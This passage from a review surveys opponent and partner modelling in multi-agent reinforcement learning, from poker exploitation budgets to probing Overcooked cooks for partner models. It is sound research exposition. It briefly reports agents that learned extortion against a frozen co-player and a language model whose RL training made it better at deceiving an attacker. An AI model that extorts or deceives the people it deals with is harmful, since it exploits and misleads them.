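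The second test was quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players can interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. The opponents were recordings of people who had played online. DRON with experts averaged 1.29 points, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary Q-learner. The difference was larger against the most cautious players, against whom DRON gained 0.56 points and the Q-learner lost 1.01. In an example from He and colleagues, DRON almost always answers just before its opponent would have.

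DRON is rewarded with its own payoff in the game, and its opponent network represents habits, such as how late a player tends to answer. A model that predicts the opponent better is not always more useful for beating it. When He and colleagues also trained the network to predict when the opponent would answer in quiz bowl, the simpler version's average reward rose from 1.04 to 1.34, but that of the version with experts fell from 1.29 to 1.00.

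### The agent's own policy as the model

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, represent the other player's goal directly. Their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), gives the agent a policy network with three inputs: the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. To choose an action, the agent runs the network with these inputs in their usual places. To improve its guess, it runs the same network from the other player's position with the two goals swapped, and looks for the goal that best explains the other player's last move:

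$$\hat g = \arg\max_g \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}},\, g,\, g_{\text{self}})$$

In practice, the agent makes about ten small adjustments to its guess after each move without changing the network's weights $\theta$.

During this search, the agent's own network computes what the agent would do if it had the other player's goal. The agent uses the result only to update its guess about that goal, and does not come to share it. When the agent acts, its own goal is back in its usual place in the network's input, and training adjusts the weights to increase the agent's own reward. The network also has an output that estimates future reward, which could in principle estimate how well the other player is doing, but SOM does not use it when inferring the goal.

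What the agent does with its guess depends on the game. In the coin game, each player has a secret colour, and the grid contains four coins in each of three colours. Both players receive the same reward:

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of coins the pair collects in the two players' colours, and $n_3$ is the number in the third colour. Collecting all eight coins in the players' colours earns 32 points, while collecting four in one player's colour and four in the third earns 0. SOM agents collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents without goal inference collected these two colours in equal numbers, even when they had learned to predict their partner's next move with about 50% accuracy.

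In the recipe game, each player needs certain items for a secret recipe, but there are enough for only one player to finish. A player receives 1 for completing its own recipe and loses 0.1 for each unneeded item it picks up. SOM agents won about 75–80% of games against agents without goal inference, which won 15–20%. In a third game, one player has to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. Both receive 3 when either reaches its goal and lose 0.1 per step. SOM's advantage was smaller in this game. Across the three games, SOM's estimate of the other player's goal settled on the right one in about 60–80% of episodes.

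Using its own policy to model the other player does not make a SOM agent care about that player. The agent collects its partner's coins in a game where those coins raise its own reward, and takes its rival's ingredients in a game where those ingredients help complete its own recipe. Training on the coin game may still give an agent some lasting tendency to help. Testing this would require letting the agent keep playing after its partner's coins no longer raised its reward, which Raileanu and colleagues did not do.

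### Encoders that reconstruct behaviour

A third approach is to compress the opponent's behaviour into an embedding (a list of numbers), as ToMnet does, and give it to a policy. In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder on pairs of episodes by the same agent. The encoder turned one episode into an embedding, which a second network used to imitate the agent in the other episode. The loss combined the imitation error with a term that pushed embeddings of the same agent together and those of different agents apart, and did not include any reward.

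The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train simulated four-legged wrestlers, some of which received their opponent's embedding as an extra input. All of them learned to beat the five opponents they trained against almost every time, but those with embeddings did better against five new ones. These wrestlers did worse when given the wrong opponent's embedding, which shows they were using it. The method also helped in a cooperative task, where a speaker tells a listener which landmark to go to and both receive the same reward. With new listeners, speakers with embeddings earned an average reward of −17.20, and those without earned −18.99.

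In a real game, an agent often can't see everything its opponent does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built LIAM, an encoder that receives only the agent's own observations and actions. During training, a decoder uses the embedding $z_t$ to reconstruct what the other agent saw, $o_t$, and what it did, $a_t$:

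$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(\hat o(z_t) - o_t\big)^2 - \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

$H$ is the length of the episode, and hats mark the decoder's outputs. The policy takes the embedding as input and trains on the agent's own reward without updating the encoder. DRON, by contrast, uses reward to train its opponent network from the start.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative, a mixed and a competitive game. In all three, it scored closer to an agent with full access to the others' behaviour than to one with no explicit model. In the cooperative game, each agent has to go to the landmark of its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. The agent sends messages and watches how the partner reacts. After ten steps, the decoder could recover the agent's colour from the embedding more than 90% of the time, so the embedding captured some of what the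 partner saw.

The information an embedding captures depends on the loss used to train it. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) compares encoders on small poker games. Grover and colleagues' method was better for predicting payoffs, but another encoder was better at identifying the player (57.8% correct against 38.9% in one game). Neither Grover's loss nor LIAM's directly trains the embedding to represent the other agent's preferences, so it captures them only if they help to reproduce or distinguish behaviour.

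### Why a best response is exploitable

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round. If it plays each move with probability one third, it breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. This is its equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Now suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses every round. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more a perfectly prepared opponent could win against it than in equilibrium. It is 0 for the equilibrium strategy and 1 for always playing paper, so the agent risks losing 1 point a round to gain 0.1.

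*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent that deliberately plays in one style until the agent adapts to it, and then exploits the adaptation. It also points out that a small error in the agent's model of the opponent reduces the agent's payoff only slightly, even if the agent plays a full best response to that model. Serious losses come when the model is badly wrong.

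Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The agent plans as if the opponent will follow the model with probability $p$ and will otherwise play as well as possible against the agent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as a pair of strategies in which the opponent's free strategy $\sigma_2^*$ is a best response to the agent's strategy $\sigma_1^*$, and

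$$\sigma_1^* \text{ is a best response to } p\,\sigma_{\text{model}} + (1-p)\,\sigma_2^*$$

At $p = 0$ the agent plays its equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it plays a full best response to the model.

Against the opponent that favours rock, the restricted response at $p = 0.9$ is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. This earns 0.067 points a round and has an exploitability of 0.33. The agent could earn the same 0.067 by playing its best response, paper, in two-thirds of the rounds and its equilibrium strategy in the rest, but its exploitability would then be 0.67. The restricted response is safer because the agent plays rock in the remaining third of rounds, and rock beats the scissors an opponent would use against paper.

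### Exploitation within a budget

The right value of $p$ depends on how much the agent knows about its opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents an agent that adjusts $p$ as evidence comes in. The main test is Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation. It treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows.

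At set points in the match, the agent computes restricted responses to this cautious model for several values of $p$. Before playing a response, the agent calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if this is more than 0.15 chips a hand. This check does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the limit, apart from a small numerical error.

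Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents, with 800 hands per match. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout. Gains are in chips per hand above equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of each match:

| Strategy | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with a perfect model | 1.169 | 6.11 |
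| Best response to the estimated model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, $p$ adjusted to the evidence | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The adjusted response earned only about 18% of what a perfect model would have brought, mostly because the agents had not yet learned enough about their opponents. Safety accounts for less of the shortfall. The agent that played a best response in half its hands used the same estimated model without a budget. Since equilibrium play counts as a gain of zero, its best-response hands must have gained about 0.45 each, still far below 1.169.

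Learning can be slow. In a separate test on the 12 opponents with small deviations, the agent found enough evidence to act against only one in 800 hands, and against seven in 5,000. When an opponent faked a weakness and then punished the response, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget. However, the check requires searching the whole game, which Li and Huang did only for small games.

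*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a single network to model and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em. In the first phase, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy while the network learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, the network learns to imitate a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to each training opponent, with more weight on the best response for more exploitable opponents. The poker payoffs affect training only through the best responses the network imitates.

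Against 12 new opponents, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play (a big blind is a standard bet). Its gain was 0.821 against a wildly aggressive opponent, but it did worse than equilibrium against four of the 12. Its worst result was −0.171, against an opponent that called too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against players who rarely fold. They conclude that an accurate opponent model is not enough, because the policy also has to learn how to use it.

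The StratFormer paper calls its agent nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it lost only 0.050 a hand against an equilibrium player. This is weaker evidence than Li and Huang's check, since an equilibrium player does not adapt to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

### When modelling pays

An opponent model takes effort to train and sometimes adds little. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied this in a grid game where two players compete for food worth one point apiece and can see only a few squares around them. Their opponent model outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading. For each move, its training target is the place where the opponent next found food. A Q-learner receives the map as an extra input and trains on its own score.

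The researchers compared this agent with a Q-learner that had no opponent model, on a map with seven scattered pieces of food. In the settings where both trained well, the agent with the model scored 0.64 more points a game when the players could see two squares, and 0.41 more when they could see five. Against an opponent that the Q-learner had not trained with, the advantage was 0.31 and 0.52 points, respectively. Against an opponent that tracked the agent and raced it to the nearest food, the advantage was only 0.12 and 0.02. That opponent's plans depend on the agent's position, which the agent already knows.

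The model also added little on a map where the food was close together. If the opponent takes one piece, another is nearby, so it hardly matters which piece the opponent was heading for. This resembles the kitchen where both stations give a reward of 10 and even a perfect partner model does not increase the reward.

To find out how the model helped, Petran and Edelkamp blanked the map after training. An agent with a view of two squares then scored 2.23 against its training opponent, down from 3.33 and below the Q-learner without a model. In settings where the plain Q-learner often failed to train properly, the agent with the model kept some of its advantage after the map was blanked, because part of the benefit came from steadier training rather than from knowing the opponent's goal during play.

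These results come from three training runs per setting. The agent never received a blank map in training, so the drop may be partly due to the unfamiliar input. The map also summarises past observations that the plain Q-learner does not receive, so some of the benefit may come from memory rather than from inferring a goal.

### The effect of a zero-sum reward

Poker is zero-sum, so the 1.169 chips a hand that an agent with a perfect model won in Leduc hold'em came from its opponents. The agent knows from the rules what its opponent wants, and the model adds knowledge of the opponent's mistakes. In the food game, the model represents the opponent's goal. The total amount of food is fixed, so an agent that uses the model to get more leaves less for its opponent. Only one player can finish in the recipe game, so the effect is much the same, although the game is not strictly zero-sum.

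The harm to the opponent comes from the reward. If $R_{\text{opp}} = -R_{\text{self}}$, an agent that gives its opponent's reward a weight of $w$ has the objective

$$U = R_{\text{self}} + w\,R_{\text{opp}} = (1 - w)\,R_{\text{self}}$$

For any $w$ below 1, the policy that maximises $U$ also maximises the agent's own reward. An agent with $w = 0.9$ would play just as ruthlessly as one with $w = 0$, and would use a correct model of its opponent to do just as much damage. Ruthless play in a zero-sum game is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no concern for its opponent, although none of the training rewards here gave an agent a reason to develop such concern.

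Modelling alone would not have this effect. SOM, LIAM and the encoder of Grover and colleagues also worked in cooperative games, where a better model raised the partner's reward as well as the agent's own. When both players receive the same reward, the objective becomes $U = (1 + w)\,R_{\text{self}}$, so an agent that gives no weight to its partner's reward ($w = 0$) has the same best policy as one that weights it equally with its own ($w = 1$).

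## Partner models that form without being trained for

SOM, LIAM and DRON all contain parts designed to model other agents. A network without such parts might also learn to represent its partner if doing so raised its score. Researchers would then have to search the network for the partner model, because the design wouldn't show where it is.

Theory gives a reason to expect such models in very capable agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment, so an agent this general would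 have to model how its partner behaves. An agent that performs only a narrow task, such as making soup, is not general in this sense, so experiments are needed to determine whether it models its partner.

### How a linear probe works

As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from those numbers. Researchers run the trained agent for many episodes, record its hidden states, and label each one with the fact, such as where the partner ended up. They fit the probe on some of the episodes and test it on the rest. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout.

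A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Such a probe can compute very little itself, so if it succeeds, the network already represents the information in an accessible form.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the next character in written records of chess games. A probe of the model's hidden state classified the player making the move as strong or weak with 90.5% accuracy. When the model had random weights, the best probe still scored 69.3%, so only the difference can be due to training.

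Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, warns that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the fact, and that later layers may never use what it finds.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Dumb* that Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings, represents threats at low ratings but makes little use of them. They chose positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Yet Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14% of these positions at ratings below 1200, compared with 89% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Retraining only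 the output layer raised the figure for ratings below 1200 to 83%.

Parts of a network can also influence its answer when probes can barely read the relevant information from them, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in networks that count objects in images. Finding out what a network uses requires changing its internal activity and observing the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in a language model that judged statements true or false, deleting features used by both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

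### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, used probes to look for partner models in a shared-reward game. Three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. The reward rises as the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent shrinks, and falls with every collision, so the team does best with one agent at each landmark. Each agent receives its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents, but not where the others are going. The network has two hidden layers and no memory.

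The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's hidden state which landmark another agent would end up covering. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They beat chance at the first step and improved as the episode went on. Probes did less well on the second hidden layer and on the raw input, and no better than chance on the agent's actions. The raw input must contain all the information, since the hidden states are computed from it, but the first layer makes it easier for a linear probe to read.

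The comparison with 33% makes this result look somewhat stronger than it is. An agent's hidden state also encodes its own destination, which the probes generally predict better than the other agents' destinations. If the three agents always ended up at different landmarks, a probe could rule out the agent's own landmark and be right half the time about each of the others, without any information about them. Accuracies near 70% are harder to explain this way, but they may still reflect simple geometry, because an agent that starts next to a landmark will probably stay there. The probes predict a destination, which need not be an intention in any richer sense.

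These figures come from agents trained with a modified method. Under the standard method, each agent came to favour one landmark. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks. A probe could predict agent 3's landmark in those episodes almost perfectly by always outputting "landmark 3", whatever the hidden state contained.

The habit also made the agents poor partners for strangers. Matiisen and colleagues put each agent with two others that always went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free. In the same run, the three agents covered all the landmarks in these shares of episodes:

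| Trained agent | Only landmark 1 free | Only landmark 2 free | Only landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

An agent and its usual partners succeeded in 48% of episodes. An agent did better when its favourite landmark was free, and almost always failed when only its least favourite was free. The agents had divided up the landmarks in training, and as long as they all keep to such a division, each gains little by working out where the others are heading.

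The modified training shuffled the agents' order at the start of each episode, so an agent could no longer rely on a partner always appearing in the same place in its input. The probe results come from agents trained this way, which did about as well with the fixed partners as with each other. Another remedy, giving each agent an ensemble of different policies, improved results among trained agents but not with unfamiliar partners.

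### A cook that assigns its partner's work

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) varied how useful a partner model would be. They used Overcooked, a cooking game that is also a common test of how well agents cooperate with people. Two cooks make soup in a small kitchen, which involves two subtasks, putting ingredients into the pot and serving the soup.

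The partner has a separate pre-trained network for each subtask and has to wait between actions. In training, the researchers drew the waiting time for each subtask independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps, so a partner might be quick with ingredients and slow at serving. The agent always waits 2 steps. It can't observe the partner's waiting times directly, but it has an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on.

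The agent's network is recurrent, so its hidden state carries over from one step to the next and serves as a memory. It trains on a reward for each soup delivered and, early in training, a bonus for preparatory steps. It has no module for modelling its partner and no prediction loss, unlike the Overcooked agents in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which are also trained to predict the next state of the kitchen.

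A simple calculation shows why the extra action matters. Suppose a partner can act every second step on one subtask and every eighth step on the other. In a 400-step episode, it can take 200 actions on the first or 50 on the second. An agent that guesses which subtask to give the partner gets 125 actions from it on average. An agent that knows the partner's speeds gets 200, and can do the other subtask itself.

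Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with a network that had no memory and with a recurrent network trained with only one partner. They tested all three in five kitchens, with partners whose waiting times were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10, two of which had also occurred in training. The agent trained with varied partners earned the most reward overall and matched its partner's work more closely to the partner's strengths. They trained each kind of agent five times per kitchen and kept the best run, so these results show what such training can produce rather than what is typical.

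The agent could also adapt within an episode. For this experiment, episodes lasted 600 steps, and in half of the training episodes the partner was replaced at an unpredictable moment. In the tests, the partner changed at step 300 from one that was fast with ingredients to one that was fast at serving. The agent assigned the first partner mostly to ingredients and the second mostly to serving. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested. The agent's hidden state also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to that of the second. However, an agent could achieve the same recovery with a cruder rule, such as changing the partner's subtask whenever production slows down.

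### An agent that could not direct its partner

Using 46 partners, the researchers then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's hidden states, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given step. At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with the partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the same analysis on the agent trained with a single partner, and on another that met the full range of partners but could not choose which subtask they did. This second agent's partner switched subtasks halfway through, so that the agent could still learn how fast the partner was at both. The probes recovered partners' speeds best from the agent that had met varied partners and could direct them, next best from the agent trained with a single partner, and worst from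 the agent that had met varied partners but could not direct them.

Variety alone therefore did not produce a good partner model in this game, probably because the agent had little use for one. In the example above, a partner that spends half the episode on each subtask takes 125 actions regardless of what the agent has learned about it. Knowing the partner's speeds could still help the agent plan its own work, but it is much less useful. Mon-Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they made the agent itself faster. In their words, the agent felt less pressure to model its partner, and it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities.

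The probes could read something about partner speed from the hidden state of the agent trained with a single partner, even though its training could not have rewarded it for telling fast partners from slow ones. Its memory may just track the state of the kitchen, where pots fill sooner with a quick partner. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found a similar effect in language-processing networks, where probes for a grammatical property did about as well whether or not the network needed that property for its task. Some of what the probes read from the best agent may also be a by-product. The difference between the agents is therefore better evidence of partner modelling than the accuracy of any one probe, especially alongside the best agent's skill at assigning work.

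However, part of the gap may come from what each agent could observe. An agent that assigns the subtasks can try its partner at both early on, while an agent that cannot assign them gets no evidence about its partner's second speed until the partner changes subtask halfway through. Feeding the same recorded episodes to both networks would help separate this effect from differences in what they had learned to remember. The agent that could not direct its partner might also store the speeds in a form that linear probes miss, a possibility that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises about failed probes in general.

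### Blind cooks

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the agent only its own position, the direction it was facing and the item it was holding, so it could not see its partner. The idea came from *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), where agents that could sense only their own movement learned to navigate new places and formed map-like representations in memory.

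The blind cook's partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. With six new partners, some nearly perfect and some completely erratic, a blind agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. A recurrent agent trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and a network without memory delivered 1.08.

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents also developed models of their partners. The soup counts are weaker evidence for this than the probes were for the sighted agents. An agent trained with unreliable partners could learn a cautious routine that works with any partner, such as always checking the pot, without estimating how competent its current partner is.

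In all of these kitchens, the agent represents its partner's ability. The partner has no preference to model, because it works on whatever subtask it has. The agent uses its model to earn a reward that both cooks share. If a partner disliked serving but served just as quickly, this training would give the agent no reason to represent the dislike. The researchers tested only one game. They expect their findings to carry over to others but have not shown this.

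### When the agent already knows

An agent that already knows its partner's strategy has no reason to learn how to infer it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple programs, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to infer from the course of play which opponent it faced.

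Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers either told them who the opponent was at the start of each game or removed the simple programs. In a separate test, an agent trained only against the programs moved quickly towards the best response to each one during a game, which suggests that it had learned to identify its opponent's strategy. One of the two training methods also taught agents to predict the course of play, but agents trained with the other method, which used reward alone, cooperated too. The evidence for a partner model here comes from the agents' behaviour rather than from a probe.

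The cooperation arose because each agent used what it inferred about the other to raise its own payoff, not out of concern for the other. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, pushing the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up better off than under mutual defection.

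*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports a similar result for goals. Its agents have extra machinery for representing their teammates' goals, so their models of those goals do not form from the task reward alone. In a foraging game, the machinery helped more when the researchers added noise to the agent's direct view of the goals.

Rewarding an agent for a task can also improve its model of someone else's beliefs. In *Playing Along* (2026), a language model played a defender that tries to mislead an attacker. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for fooling the attacker also made it better at modelling the attacker's beliefs. Rewarding it only for modelling those beliefs made it better at fooling the attacker.

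### Altering the partner model

Researchers could test directly whether the soup-making agent uses its partner model by changing the model but not the real partner. For example, they could rewrite "fast with ingredients" as "fast at serving" in the agent's hidden state and see whether the agent reassigns the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not run this test, but they suggest a related experiment for future work, in which an agent starts an episode with the hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. If that state contains a usable partner model, the agent should adapt faster than it would from a blank start.

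This kind of test has worked for other contents of an agent's memory. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers used what their probes had learned to alter a puzzle-solving agent's internal plan, which made the agent form and carry out a worse one. When the agent has a partner, the test has to continue after the change. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an altered action changes the history on which all later decisions depend, so examining a single move can miss the main effect. In the kitchen, the partner's real speed would also soon contradict the altered memory.

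Karvonen altered the chess-playing language model's estimate of skill by adding a vector that represents the difference between strong and weak play. On boards that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's win rate against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level from 16.7% to 43.2%. Subtracting the vector reduced it to 5.9%. One explanation is that the random moves resembled weak play, so the unaltered model continued in that style. The estimate of skill evidently affects the model's moves. But the model learned only to predict text, and it estimates the skill of the players it imitates, which is different from judging an opponent in order to respond well.

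Changing an internal variable is easier if the researchers put it there. The agents in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learned named concepts, including range and target, and based their actions on them. Setting the range concept to 1 made the agents much more likely to try to tag an opponent. This confirms that the agents use the concepts they were given, but doesn't show what an agent would learn to represent by itself.

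*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), a study of mice and artificial agents, provides the closest test on agents trained by reward alone. The researchers trained two recurrent agents, an explorer and a chaser, each on its own reward. The explorer's goal was to visit new squares, and the chaser's was to obstruct it by colliding with it. Classifiers could tell from an agent's hidden state whether the other was approaching or escaping, but not when the agents had been trained without collision rewards or sight of their partner. The chaser represented the explorer's behaviour more strongly than the explorer represented the chaser's, and chasers with stronger representations made more collisions.

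Zhang and colleagues then identified patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two networks. When they removed the ten strongest of these shared patterns from the chaser's hidden state before it chose each action, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of other activity at random had no significant effect.

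The chaser's pursuit therefore depends on activity related to its partner. This activity may include more than a partner model, since the shared patterns in mice also reflected the animal's own behaviour. Replacing a representation, rather than removing it, could also show much more precisely how the chaser uses the information. For example, researchers could change "escaping" to "approaching" and check whether the chaser acts as though the explorer were coming towards it. Still, the chaser represents the explorer's movement and uses this information to block the explorer.

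## Overcooked agents built to work with people

Nearly all the partners in the experiments so far were programs. People are harder to model because they differ in skill and habits, adapt to whoever they play with, and may want something other than a high score. Much of the research on agents that cooperate with people uses Overcooked, the cooking game in which Mon-Williams and colleagues studied partners with assignable subtasks. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* counts more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice or prior agreement.

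### Soups and a shared score

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, created this test by simplifying the commercial video game Overcooked. The two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both players get 20 points for each soup served, whoever did the work.

The five original kitchens pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room the cooks bump into each other, and in Asymmetric Advantages each is better placed for a different job. In Coordination Ring they have to agree which way to walk round a narrow loop. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

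The shared reward suits a partner who only wants to serve soups. A person may want other things too, and the agent gets no reward for helping with them.

### Why self-play fails with people

Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as the other players, has produced very strong agents for competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why it works less well in shared-reward games. In a zero-sum game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a shared-reward game, the agent plans for its partner's best move. It aims for an outcome worth 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

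Self-play agents also develop conventions, which are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that help players coordinate because each expects the others to follow them. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually acted as if their partner would go round in one particular direction for a given job. People had no such rule, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

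### A clone in place of the person

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a behavioural clone on each set. A behavioural clone is a model that imitates recorded human play, and it often replaces a person in experiments. Each clone receives 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, and outputs a probability for each action. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the person took. They used one clone as a training partner and the other in place of an unfamiliar person in the tests.

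The researchers then made the first clone part of the environment, which reduced the task to a single-agent problem. They trained an agent on the reward for soups and added bonuses for preparatory steps, gradually reducing the bonuses to zero. The agent's network has no memory, so it can't learn about a particular person during a game. Any partner model it has is a general model of how people play, built into its weights, and the agent uses it to raise the shared score.

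They also built a planner, which searches for the best sequence of actions given a model of the partner. It was fast enough for only two of the kitchens. With an exact model of its partner, the planner did much better than one that assumed an optimal partner. When it used one clone as its model and played with the other, it got stuck in loops, although both clones came from recordings of the same group of people.

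Self-play agents scored far less with the test clone than with copies of themselves, and the agent trained with a clone did much better with it. In the user study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, or one trained in a population of agents that learned together. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

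The advantage was smaller with people than with the clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the clone could not do. They also note that the clone-trained agent might have done well because a clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposes its partner to more situations. This could help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They consider this explanation unlikely, but the next method gives it some support.

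### Partners of varied skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, assume that people differ in skill and in how they settle arbitrary choices, such as who steps left to let the other pass. Their method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 agents trained separately in self-play. The researchers save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end, which gives 96 partners of varying skill. A new agent then learns a best response to all of them while their policies stay fixed. It earns the shared reward for soups, and its network has a memory, so it can infer what kind of partner it has from the early part of a game.

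The fictitious co-play agent did much better for having trained with weaker partners as well as fully trained ones. When tested with a behavioural clone, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. When tested with an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0.

The agent was trained without human data, but in a study with 114 people it scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a clone of human players, and people preferred it as a partner. The clone learned from only half of five human games per kitchen, so a better clone might have narrowed the gap. Still, an agent evidently doesn't need to train with an accurate imitation of people to work well with them.

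### Partners with incompatible conventions

Separate training runs often produce conventions that differ only trivially, such as two routes to the same pot. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count a new convention as different only if it works badly with the earlier ones. Their method, CoMeDi, adds one convention at a time by minimising

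$$L(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n,\pi_n) + \alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^*) - \beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

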